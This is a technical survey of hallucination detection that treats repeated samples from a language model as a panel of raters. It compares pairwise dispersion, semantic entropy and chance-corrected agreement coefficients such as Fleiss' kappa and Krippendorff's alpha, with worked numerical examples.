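# Repeated samples from one language model as a panel of raters: chance-corrected agreement as a hallucination signal

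## Repeated sampling and the language of reliability studies

A language model asked the same question ten times may give the same name or date each time, or several different ones. Many systems treat this variation as a warning sign, on the assumption that the model probably has little basis for an answer that changes between attempts. Researchers who study human judgement have been measuring a similar kind of agreement for much longer. When several doctors diagnose the same patients, some of their diagnoses would match even if every doctor picked at random, and coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for these chance matches. A natural proposal is to treat each of the model's answers as one rater's verdict and apply the same correction. It takes both mathematics and experiment to determine whether this detects made-up answers better than plain disagreement does,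 or better than semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

### Why one prompt gives several answers

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a given prompt, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the provider sets. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through this calculation for a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

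At T = 1 the first token has probability 0.637. A greedy decoder always picks the most probable token, so under fixed conditions it produces the same text on every run. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, and here it picks something other than the top token in more than a third of draws. Since the model computes each token from the text before it, a single early difference can change the rest of the answer.

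| Temperature | Probabilities of the four tokens | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869, 0.087, 0.043, 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637, 0.202, 0.142, 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453, 0.255, 0.214, 0.079 | 0.32 |

The probabilities come from Hydari and Iqbal, and the last column is calculated from them. Two independent draws both land on a token of probability p with probability p², so the chance of a match is the sum of these squares over the four tokens. The model and its scores are the same in all three rows, but agreement between draws falls from about three quarters to about a third as the temperature rises. An agreement figure therefore means little without the temperature at which the samples were drawn.

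Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both raise agreement by cutting off the unlikely tokens. Runs can also differ for reasons other than random draws. Hydari and Iqbal list the way a provider batches requests, numerical details of the hardware, and unannounced changes of model version.

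Variation across repeated answers is informative only when the temperature is in a middle range. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, put the same question to a model repeatedly to fill a food database. They point out that deterministic decoding removes the signal, while too much randomness hides it in artificial noise. They could not choose the temperature themselves, because the provider of their model, gpt-5-mini, fixes it at 1.

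### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination, in the usual sense, is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts, and a single mention in the training text gives it little to learn from. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from this: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of them before any further training. Later training does not eliminate hallucinations, they argue, because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't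 know", so guessing gives a better expected score. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

A guess of this kind should vary across samples, which are answers drawn at random for the same prompt. Suppose a date appeared so often in a model's training data that the model gives it probability 0.95. Two samples will then match at least 90% of the time. If the model instead has no information about the date and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, two samples will match once in 365 tries on average. A real model will favour some dates, but the method relies on the contrast between these two cases.

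Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, when asked what the cancer drug Sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, although the instructions were identical. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B named Portugal every time as the country whose national music is fado, but it said that the protein STARD10 regulates the cell skeleton in one sample, meiotic recombination in another and fat metabolism in a third. The researchers drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and varied only the seed.

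They distinguished confabulation from errors that a model repeats every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training text. Measuring how much the samples vary does not detect these repeated errors.

How much fabricated answers can vary also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" in ten independent trials, and it answered either 2 or 3 each time. The correct count is 1, so every answer was wrong. Because the ten answers took only two values, at least 20 of the 45 possible pairs must have matched, whereas three attempts at the birthday question produced no matches. The model fabricated answers to both questions, but raw agreement would make its answers to the first look much safer.

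### Raters, units and labels

A reliability study tests whether a way of classifying things gives stable results by having several people (raters) independently assign the same things (units) to categories (labels). In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio state the underlying assumption that if different people consistently produce similar labels, they have probably understood the instructions in the same way and can be expected to keep labelling consistently. The labels then depend on the units rather than on who labelled them. High agreement is a precondition for the labels being true, but it does not establish that they are, because, as Artstein and Poesio remark, two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

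When a reliability study is applied to a language model, each question is a unit, each sample is a rater, and the sample's answer, once sorted into a category, is a label. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) describes the version of the study that fits best. It requires the same number of raters for every unit but allows them to be different people from one unit to the next. This suits samples, since the third sample on one question has no particular connection with the third sample on another. The labels fit less well. Human raters normally choose from a list that the researchers drew up beforehand, whereas a model writes free text, and the list of labels is often created only when someone compares the answers.

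Repeated sampling and reliability studies can store their data in the same table, with one row per unit and one column per label. Each cell holds the number of raters who gave that unit that label. Let N be the number of units, m the number of samples per unit, and n_ij the count in row i and column j, so that each row adds up to m. Here is an invented example with N = 3 multiple-choice questions and m = 10 samples per question.

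| Question | A | B | C | Agreeing pairs | P_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 24 of 45 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 45 of 45 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 45 | 0.27 |

The observed agreement on a unit, P_i, is the share of pairs of samples that carry the same label. Ten samples form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. On the first question the seven samples with label A form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs among themselves and the three with label B form 3, which makes 24 agreeing pairs, and 24/45 is 0.53. In general

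P_i = [n_i1(n_i1 − 1) + n_i2(n_i2 − 1) + …] / [m(m − 1)],

with one term for each label. The mean of P_i over all the units is P_o, in this case 81/135, or exactly 0.6. One more symbol completes the set. P_e, chance agreement, is the agreement one would expect if the labels did not depend on the unit at all, and there is more than one way to calculate it.

P_i is easily confused with the share of samples that give the most common answer, which some authors also call agreement. On the first question, that share is 0.7, while P_i is 0.53. The two usually rise and fall together, but a threshold that suits one will not suit the other.

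### Measuring how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones

Researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty score on answers already marked right or wrong, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and 1 is perfect.

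Five invented answers are enough to calculate one. The score is pairwise dispersion, which is simply 1 − P_i.

| Answer | Split of the ten samples | Dispersion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0.00 | right |
| b | 9, 1 | 0.20 | right |
| c | 8, 2 | 0.36 | wrong |
| d | 7, 3 | 0.47 | right |
| e | 4, 3, 3 | 0.73 | wrong |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. Answer e scores higher than all three right answers, and answer c scores higher than a and b but lower than d. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half. When the samples differ, researchers still have to decide which answer to mark as right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues marked one further answer, drawn at the low temperature of 0.1.

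AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all five by 100 or squaring them leaves it at 5/6. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC for this reason. Agreement among a handful of samples is a coarse measure whose possible values depend on the number of samples, and it shouldn't be read as the probability of being right. Their score was the share of samples that give the majority answer. On science and engineering questions, averaged over three models, it reached an AUROC of 0.67 with two samples and 0.76 with eight. With two samples the share can only be 1 or 0.5, so many pairs of answers must have tied scores.

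AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, so it does not change if a correction for chance subtracts the same amount from every question's agreement and divides by the same positive amount. A correction can improve the ranking only by adjusting some questions differently from others.

### Agreement of 0.6 on two kinds of question

There is good reason for such different treatment. If ten samples split 8 to 2 on a yes/no question, observed agreement is 0.64. If eight of ten samples give the same date for a birthday and the other two each give a different date, it is 0.62, so by raw dispersion the birthday is very slightly more doubtful. But coin flips would agree half the time on the yes/no question, while random dates would almost never agree. Eight matching dates therefore look like much stronger evidence that something in the model favours that answer than an 8 to 2 split on the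 yes/no question.

Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why raw agreement cannot be compared across studies. First, it depends on the number of labels. Raters who choose evenly at random agree on half of the units when there are two labels and on a third when there are three. Second, it depends on how unevenly raters use the labels. If 95% of all labels are of one kind, two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of the units, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a reliability study from health care, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but its Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement, was 0.027.

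Izzard and colleagues have already built a correction of this sort into their food database. They take the share of samples that give the most common answer and rescale it so that chance agreement scores 0 and unanimity scores 1. They set chance at 0.5 for a yes/no field, 1/k for a field with k fixed options, and 0 for an open field. Eight matching samples out of ten therefore score 0.6 on a yes/no field, 0.73 on a field with four options, and 0.8 on an open field. The system accepts a value at a score of 0.90, which requires 95% of samples to agree on a yes/no field and 90% on an open one. The scale of the scores matters here as well as their order, because a fixed threshold decides what enters the database.

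These baselines treat chance as an even draw from the available options. A language model without the relevant fact may instead favour one answer, such as "yes" or 1 January, whatever the question. Chance correction is meant to put yes/no and open questions on one scale, but how well it does so depends on how accurately P_e is estimated.

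## Pairwise dispersion and semantic entropy

A correction for chance is useful only if it improves on scores that researchers can already compute from the same samples. The main ones are pairwise dispersion, the share of pairs of samples that disagree, and semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and applies Shannon's formula for uncertainty to the groups. Both can be computed from the number of samples in each group, but they sometimes rank two questions in opposite orders.

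### From samples to semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures entropy over meanings instead of exact strings. Entropy over exact strings counts "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as different outcomes, so differences in wording raise it even when all the samples give the same answer.

The procedure starts by drawing m samples, which Farquhar and colleagues do with top-k set to 50 and top-p to 0.9. The samples are then grouped by entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. For example, "The company launched the service on 1 October 1998" entails "The company launched the service in 1998", but the second does not entail the first, so the two answers go in different groups.

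A second model judges entailment. It can be a small classifier trained for the task or a general language model such as GPT-3.5. It receives the question along with the answers, because a one-word answer such as "Paris" entails nothing on its own. The algorithm compares each sample in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten samples need at most 45 comparisons. Checking only one member per group assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, but the model's judgments are not always transitive, and grouping errors directly affect the score.

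The next step is to assign each group a probability. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a group is the sum over its distinct answers. Because products shrink as answers get longer, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, though they acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. They then rescale the group values to add up to 1. When token probabilities are unavailable, they use the share of samples in each group, n_j/m, and call the resulting measure discrete semantic entropy.

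The last step is the entropy itself:

SE = −Σ p_j log p_j,

with one term for each group. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The score is 0 when all samples share one meaning, and in the count-based version it reaches its maximum, log m, when no two samples do.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the two Paris answers mean the same thing and form one group with probability 0.9.

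The 2023 paper estimated the sum differently, by averaging −log p over the observed groups with equal weight. In the second version of the example, this gives 1.20 nats if both meanings appear, because the rare "London" counts as much as "Paris". The later estimator weights each group by its probability, which Farquhar and colleagues found works much better.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) computed the group probabilities for five models from both counts and token probabilities, and found almost identical distributions on average. Count-based semantic entropy is therefore a fair stand-in for the token-probability version in a comparison with agreement measures, which also use counts.

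### The probability that two samples differ

Pairwise dispersion uses the same groups and a simpler sum. Suppose a model's answer to some question has label j with probability p_j. As with single tokens, two independent samples match with probability Σp_j², so they differ with probability 1 − Σp_j². Ecologists call the probability of differing the Gini–Simpson index and use it for the chance that two animals caught at random belong to different species.

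The dispersion of a set of samples, 1 − P_i, is an unbiased estimate of this index, meaning that its average over repeated sampling equals the true value. If each pair of samples is scored 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, every pair has the expected score 1 − Σp_j², and so does the mean over all 45 pairs. Each sample belongs to nine pairs, but this overlap affects only how much the estimate varies. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic, and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the same proof in general form.

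Putting the observed shares n_j/m directly into 1 − Σp_j² gives a slightly smaller number, because that calculation also pairs each sample with itself. The exact relation is

1 − P_i = [m/(m − 1)] × [1 − Σ(n_j/m)²].

For a 7/3 split of ten samples, the right-hand side is 10/9 × 0.42, or 0.467. The factor does not affect the ranking of questions if they all have the same number of samples, but it can when the number varies. For example, two samples that differ give 0.5 without the factor and 1 with it.

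Other uncertainty scores contain the same quantity. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) work with models that process images, audio and video as well as text. They average 1 − p over the sampled responses, where p is the model's own probability for each response, and prove that this average is also an unbiased estimate of 1 − Σp². This estimate treats different wordings as different responses, so it rises even when the model only rephrases itself. They add a separate term for how far apart the responses are in meaning. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the negative logarithm of the matching probability, known as the Rényi entropy of order 2, in a form for continuous distributions. The logarithm preserves order, so this score and the Gini–Simpson index rank questions identically when computed from the same matching probabilities.

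### When the two scores rank questions differently

Here are four ways in which ten samples can split, with both scores computed from counts.

| Split of the ten samples | Pairwise dispersion | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.378 | 0.639 |
| 7, 3 | 0.467 | 0.611 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.533 | 0.940 |
| 5, 5 | 0.556 | 0.693 |

The even split between two answers is the most uncertain of the four cases by dispersion, but by entropy it is clearly less uncertain than seven matching answers and three strays. The first two rows show the same reversal on a smaller scale.

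The reason is how much a rare answer adds to each score. Apart from the factor m/(m − 1), both scores are averages over the samples. A sample whose label has share p contributes 1 − p to dispersion and −ln p to entropy. At p = 0.5 these contributions are 0.50 and 0.69, but at p = 0.1 they are 0.90 and 2.30. As p approaches 0, the contribution to dispersion approaches 1, while the contribution to entropy grows without limit. In the 7/1/1/1 split, the three strays supply 0.69 of the 0.94 nats of entropy, but only 0.27 of the 0.48 dispersion before the factor is applied. Lau and colleagues likewise observe that their own score is less sensitive than Shannon entropy to a long tail of improbable answers, and that its estimates typically vary less when samples are few.

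The mathematics alone cannot show which ordering is better for finding errors, because that depends on what the minority answers mean. If only one label can be correct, at most five of the ten samples in the 5/5 split are right, whereas seven may be right in the 7/1/1/1 split, which favors dispersion. But three different answers that each appear once also suggest that the model would produce more alternatives if sampled again, and the 5/5 split may only mean that the grouping step separated a date from the matching year. Both of these points favor entropy.

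The two scores also disagree less often than the example may suggest. With only two labels, both depend only on the larger share and fall as it rises, so they always rank yes/no questions the same way. Five samples can split in seven ways: 5, 4/1, 3/2, 3/1/1, 2/2/1, 2/1/1/1, or all different. Dispersion and entropy both rise at every step of that list, so with five samples or fewer they give the same ranking and the same AUROC. At six samples, a few splits tie on dispersion but not on entropy. The first reversal, between 5/1/1 and 4/3, appears at seven.

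This matters in practice because Farquhar and colleagues advise users that about five samples are plenty. At that size, the choice between the two scores makes no real difference to anyone working from counts. A published AUROC for discrete semantic entropy on five samples is also the AUROC of pairwise dispersion on the same groups.

### Why entropy comes out too low in small samples

Dispersion is correct on average for any number of samples from two upwards, but count-based entropy is not. If a model gives either of two answers with equal probability, its true entropy is 0.693 nats. Two samples match half the time, giving an entropy estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.693. The estimate therefore averages 0.347, half the true value. Dispersion is 0 when the samples match and 1 when they differ, so it averages 0.5, which is the true probability that two samples differ.

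Much of the shortfall comes from meanings that the samples miss. A model that guesses a birthday evenly among 365 dates has an entropy of 5.90 nats, but ten samples cannot give an estimate above 2.30. Samples can also miss meanings when there are far fewer of them. McCabe and colleagues consider a simple distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as probable as the first, the third is a third as probable as the first, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten samples.

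Using token probabilities does not solve the problem, because rescaling the observed groups' probabilities to add up to 1 discards the probability of all unobserved answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with a question about whose coronation a march was written for. In one scenario the five sampled answers hold 0.8 of the model's total probability, and in the other only 0.4. After rescaling, the groups have the same probabilities in both scenarios, so the semantic entropy is 1.55 bits in both (using base-2 logarithms). Their method keeps the leftover probability and spreads it over all possible meanings, which gives 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second.

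When only counts are available, one has to estimate how much is missing. McCabe and colleagues borrow a method from ecology, where a survey that finds many species only once has probably overlooked others. Let f_1 be the number of labels that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of the labels already seen is C = 1 − f_1/m. The Chao–Shen estimator of entropy multiplies each observed share by C, giving q_j = C × n_j/m, and then computes

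H = −Σ q_j ln q_j / [1 − (1 − q_j)^m].

The denominator is the probability that a label with probability q_j appears at least once in m draws. Dividing by it gives more weight to the rare labels that did appear, to compensate for similar ones that did not.

In the earlier example, this correction widens the entropy gap between the two splits. The 5/5 split has no label that occurs only once, and its entropy barely changes, from 0.693 to 0.694. The 7/1/1/1 split has three such labels, so C is 0.7 and the entropy rises from 0.940 to 1.43. Dispersion, which needs no correction, is still higher for the 5/5 split. The two scores rank the splits differently because they measure different things, so better estimation will not make them agree.

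The Good–Turing estimate fails when every sample has its own label, since C is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore add a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from graded entailment probabilities between the answers. They use the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone when the first is undefined. They tested estimates from ten samples against the likelihood-based entropy of 100 samples, which they treated as the true value. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 2.04 with plain counts, 1.31 with Chao–Shen and 0.73 with the combined method. For Gemma 3 on the general-knowledge questions of HotpotQA, where there was little to correct, the error fell only from 0.09 to 0.06.

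McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution. In their simulations, the estimators with the least bias tended to vary most from one sample to the next. Their method searches for a self-consistent amount of missing probability, meaning a value that, when assumed, makes the expected missing amount equal to it. In simulations of ten draws from each of 72 distributions, this method had the lowest average error wherever there were more labels than draws.

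*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates entropy with a Bayesian method. The method starts with a prior belief about the distribution over K meanings, updates it with the observed counts, and averages the entropy over the updated belief. The updated belief is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + n_j, where α is a constant chosen in advance. With K = 2 and α = 1, two matching samples give an expected entropy of 0.46 nats and ten matching samples give 0.25. Plain counts give 0 in both cases, although ten matching answers are much stronger evidence of low entropy than two.

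The number of possible meanings, K, isn't known beforehand, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate its distribution from 200 training questions and average over it. They also use token probabilities to set a lower bound on the probability of each sampled meaning. If the model gave the sentence "It's Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" has a probability of at least 0.9, and the method rules out distributions that give it less. One sample is then enough for a rough estimate. The method can also keep sampling until the posterior variance of the entropy is small enough, which takes fewer samples for easy questions than for hard ones. On average it needed 59% as many samples as the original procedure to reach the same AUROC.

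With two samples per trivia question from Llama 2, Ciosek and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.670 for plain counts and 0.737 for their Bayesian method. Two samples either match or differ, so any score that uses only the counts and is higher when they differ must give the same ranking, however well it corrects for bias. The gain must therefore come from the token probabilities, and Ciosek and colleagues describe the bounds derived from these probabilities as key to their results. For ranking questions that all have the same small number of samples, removing the bias from entropy may matter less than adding information that the counts lack.

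### Answers that are similar but not the same

Sorting answers into labels treats any two answers with different labels as completely different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". This loses the most information for long answers, where nearly every sample may end up in its own group. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that discrete semantic entropy is then close to log m whatever the answers contain. Dispersion is likewise close to 1.

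Dispersion extends easily to graded differences. One replaces the scores of 0 and 1 with a distance d between the two answers and again takes the mean over all pairs. The expected value is

Q = Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k d_jk,

which is Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao. If every two different labels are at distance 1, Q is simply 1 − Σp_j². The earlier argument about pairs did not depend on the scores being 0 or 1, so the mean over distinct pairs is unbiased here too. If "apple" and "granny smith" are at distance 0.2 and both are at distance 1 from "house", three samples with these answers have a dispersion of 0.73 instead of 1.

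*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies Rao's measure to sets of 50 responses from one model. A vector of length 1 represents the meaning of each response, and the distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Q then equals 1 minus the squared length of the average vector, so there is no need to compare the pairs one by one. This version includes the pairing of each response with itself, and multiplying by 50/49 removes those pairings from the average, as 10/9 did above. A widely used score that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023 also measures average pairwise distance, according to *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025).

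Kernel language entropy also extends semantic entropy. It starts with a matrix of similarities between all pairs of samples, scaled so that the diagonal adds up to 1. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix replace the group probabilities, and the score is −Σλ ln λ, known in physics as the von Neumann entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers (s = 0) give 0.693 nats, identical ones (s = 1) give 0, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33.

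Nikitin and colleagues fill the matrix by treating the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between answers that the entailment model rates as more strongly supporting each other. Similarity then spreads along the links, as heat would, for a time t that the user sets. They also prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their method. If all answers within a group count as identical and answers in different groups as unrelated, the matrix's non-zero eigenvalues equal the group probabilities.

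The two graded measures are related in the same way as the two simple ones. If each sample has similarity 1 to itself, then 1 − Σλ² is Rao's quadratic entropy with distance 1 − s², so kernel language entropy differs from it only in giving small eigenvalues more weight. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) makes that weight adjustable by using the Rényi family of entropies, whose order determines how much the score reflects dominant or rare meanings. Researchers have not settled on one version, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares the plain, corrected and von Neumann scores.

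### Observed disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. D_o is the mean distance between pairs of labels on the same unit, averaged over units with each unit weighted by its number of labels. If every question has m samples, D_o is the mean pairwise dispersion, and for unordered categories it equals 1 − P_o. The weights account for samples that are missing, for example because the model refused to answer, and a question with only one usable answer is excluded.

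The choice of distance can depend on the type of answer. For numbers, the usual choice is the squared difference, and its mean over pairs is twice the sample variance. For example, if four samples give the years 1998, 1998, 1999 and 2001, the sample variance is 2 and the mean squared difference is 4.

For a single question, alpha's observed disagreement equals pairwise dispersion, whether or not the distances are graded. If alpha detects made-up answers better than dispersion does, the improvement must come from D_e.

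## Coefficients that correct agreement for chance

The expected disagreement D_e in Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − P_e, where P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha is one of several coefficients that compare observed agreement with P_e, and they differ mainly in how they calculate P_e. On the same data, one method can give a coefficient near 0.9 while another gives one just below zero.

### The common formula

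The coefficients share the form

(P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Artstein and Poesio describe the ratio (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e) as the proportion of possible agreement beyond chance that actually occurred. It is 1 at full agreement, 0 when agreement is at chance level, and −P_e/(1 − P_e) if no two raters ever agree. It can also be written as 1 − (1 − P_o)/(1 − P_e), which has the same form as alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e.

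For a fixed P_o, the coefficient falls as P_e rises. It also becomes more sensitive to changes in P_o, because the denominator shrinks. One more disagreement in 100 units lowers the coefficient by 0.02 if P_e is 0.5 and by about 0.11 if P_e is 0.905.

An invented example shows how much the choice of P_e can matter. A model checks 100 claims in two separate runs and labels each claim "yes" (true) or "no" (false). Both runs label the same 90 claims "yes". They disagree on the other 10, and each run labels five of those "yes". Observed agreement is 0.90, and 190 of the 200 labels are "yes".

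| Coefficient | Chance agreement P_e | P_e in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 1/k | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | Σ(n_j/n)² | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa | Σ a_j b_j | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)] | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ(n_j/n)(1 − n_j/n) / (k − 1) | 0.095 | 0.89 |

In these formulas, k is the number of available labels, n_j is the number of times label j occurs in the whole table, and n is the total number of labels in the table, here 200. For Cohen's kappa, a_j and b_j are the shares of units that the first and second raters give label j. The formula for alpha is the version for unordered labels.

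### Bennett's S: every label equally likely

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed S in 1954. They assumed that raters labelling at random would use all k labels equally often. This gives a baseline of 1/k, which Izzard and colleagues also chose for fields with fixed options.

Statisticians have reinvented S under many names. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) lists Holley and Guilford's G and the "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa" among the equivalents of S. With two labels, S equals 2P_o − 1, so some critics say it makes no real adjustment for chance.

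Anyone can also raise S by increasing k with labels that no rater would use, as Scott objected in 1955. If the instructions for the 100 claims also offered "unclear" and neither run ever chose it, S would rise from 0.80 to 0.85. With ten labels it would be 0.89, even though the answers would be the same. Brennan and Prediger defended the even distribution in 1981 as the best model of chance when nothing is known about the true distribution. Artstein and Poesio reply that one can estimate the distribution afterwards from the labels the raters chose, as the other coefficients do.

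### Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa: the pooled labels

Scott assumed that a rater who assigns labels at random still uses each category as often as it occurs in the world. The best available estimate of these frequencies is each label's share of the raters' combined output. In the example, the shares are 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", so P_e is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. The two runs agreed on a slightly smaller proportion of claims, so pi is slightly negative. The sum of squared shares is smallest when the shares are equal, as S assumes, so pi can never exceed S.

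Fleiss extended pi to more than two raters in 1971, defining chance agreement as the probability that an arbitrary pair of raters would match. One of the data sets in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* comes from Fleiss's paper, in which six psychiatrists diagnosed 30 patients using five categories.

Fleiss named his coefficient kappa, but it generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for a lot of later confusion. Many studies that report a kappa for several raters are reporting Fleiss' coefficient.

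The earlier table of three multiple-choice questions with ten samples each shows the calculation for more raters. Labels A, B and C occur 11, 16 and 3 times among the 30 samples, so P_e is (11² + 16² + 3²)/30², or 0.43. Observed agreement was 0.6, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.30. P_e is the same for all three questions, so correcting each question's agreement with it would not change how the questions rank.

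### Cohen's kappa: separate habits for each rater

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, allows for one rater saying "yes" more often than another. The probability that both raters choose label j by chance is a_j × b_j, where a_j and b_j are the shares of each rater's answers that are j. In the example, both runs answer "yes" 95 times, so their shares are equal and kappa equals Scott's pi.

Suppose instead that the first run answers "yes" to all 100 claims and the second to only 90. The claims still divide into 90 agreements and 10 splits, and pi is still −0.05. For kappa, P_e falls to 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, so kappa rises to exactly 0. Kappa is never lower than pi, and for a given level of observed agreement it rises as the raters diverge in how often they answer "yes". Several statisticians have called this a paradox, since it seems to reward raters for being different.

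Artstein and Poesio explain the difference between pi and kappa with two stock analysts, an optimist who usually recommends buying and a pessimist who usually recommends selling. The two will agree less often than like-minded analysts, so their advice is less reproducible, and pi measures this. But when they do agree on a stock, their advice deserves more confidence, and kappa reflects that. Artstein and Poesio recommend coefficients with pooled labels, such as pi and alpha, for judging whether a labelling procedure would give the same results with other raters.

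In practice, the difference is usually small, and it shrinks as raters are added. In a study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a variant based on each rater's own frequencies and found no difference beyond the third decimal place. Cohen's kappa also requires a record of which rater gave each label, and a table of counts per question does not contain this. Whether samples from one model have stable identities is a separate question.

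### Krippendorff's alpha: all pairs of labels

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents alpha as a way of judging how far data "can be trusted to represent something worthy of analysis". Artstein and Poesio trace it back to the analysis of variance. If raters assign numbers, reliable data should vary little within a unit compared with the data as a whole, and alpha is

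1 − (variance within units) / (total variance).

For example, suppose that two samples answer one question with 1 and 3 and another with 11 and 13. The variance within each question is 2, the variance of all four numbers is 34.7, and alpha is 0.94. If the answers to the second question were 2 and 4 instead, the variance within each question would still be 2, but the variance of all four numbers would be only 1.67 and alpha would fall to −0.2. Alpha falls because its denominator, the variance of all four numbers, depends partly on how much the answers differ between questions.

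Mean squared differences between pairs of labels give the same ratio, and any other distance d_jl can take their place. The expected disagreement is

D_e = Σ_j Σ_l n_j n_l d_jl / [n(n − 1)],

which is the mean distance between two different entries drawn from the entire table, regardless of unit. For unordered labels every mismatch has distance 1, and 1 − D_e is the chance agreement in the table above. Alpha then differs from Fleiss' kappa only because it draws the two entries without replacement, while Fleiss' formula effectively allows an entry to be paired with itself. The exact relation is

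1 − alpha = (1 − Fleiss' kappa) × (n − 1)/n.

The correction raises the coefficient from −0.053 to −0.047 with 200 labels, and from 0.30 to 0.32 for the three multiple-choice questions, which have only 30 labels.

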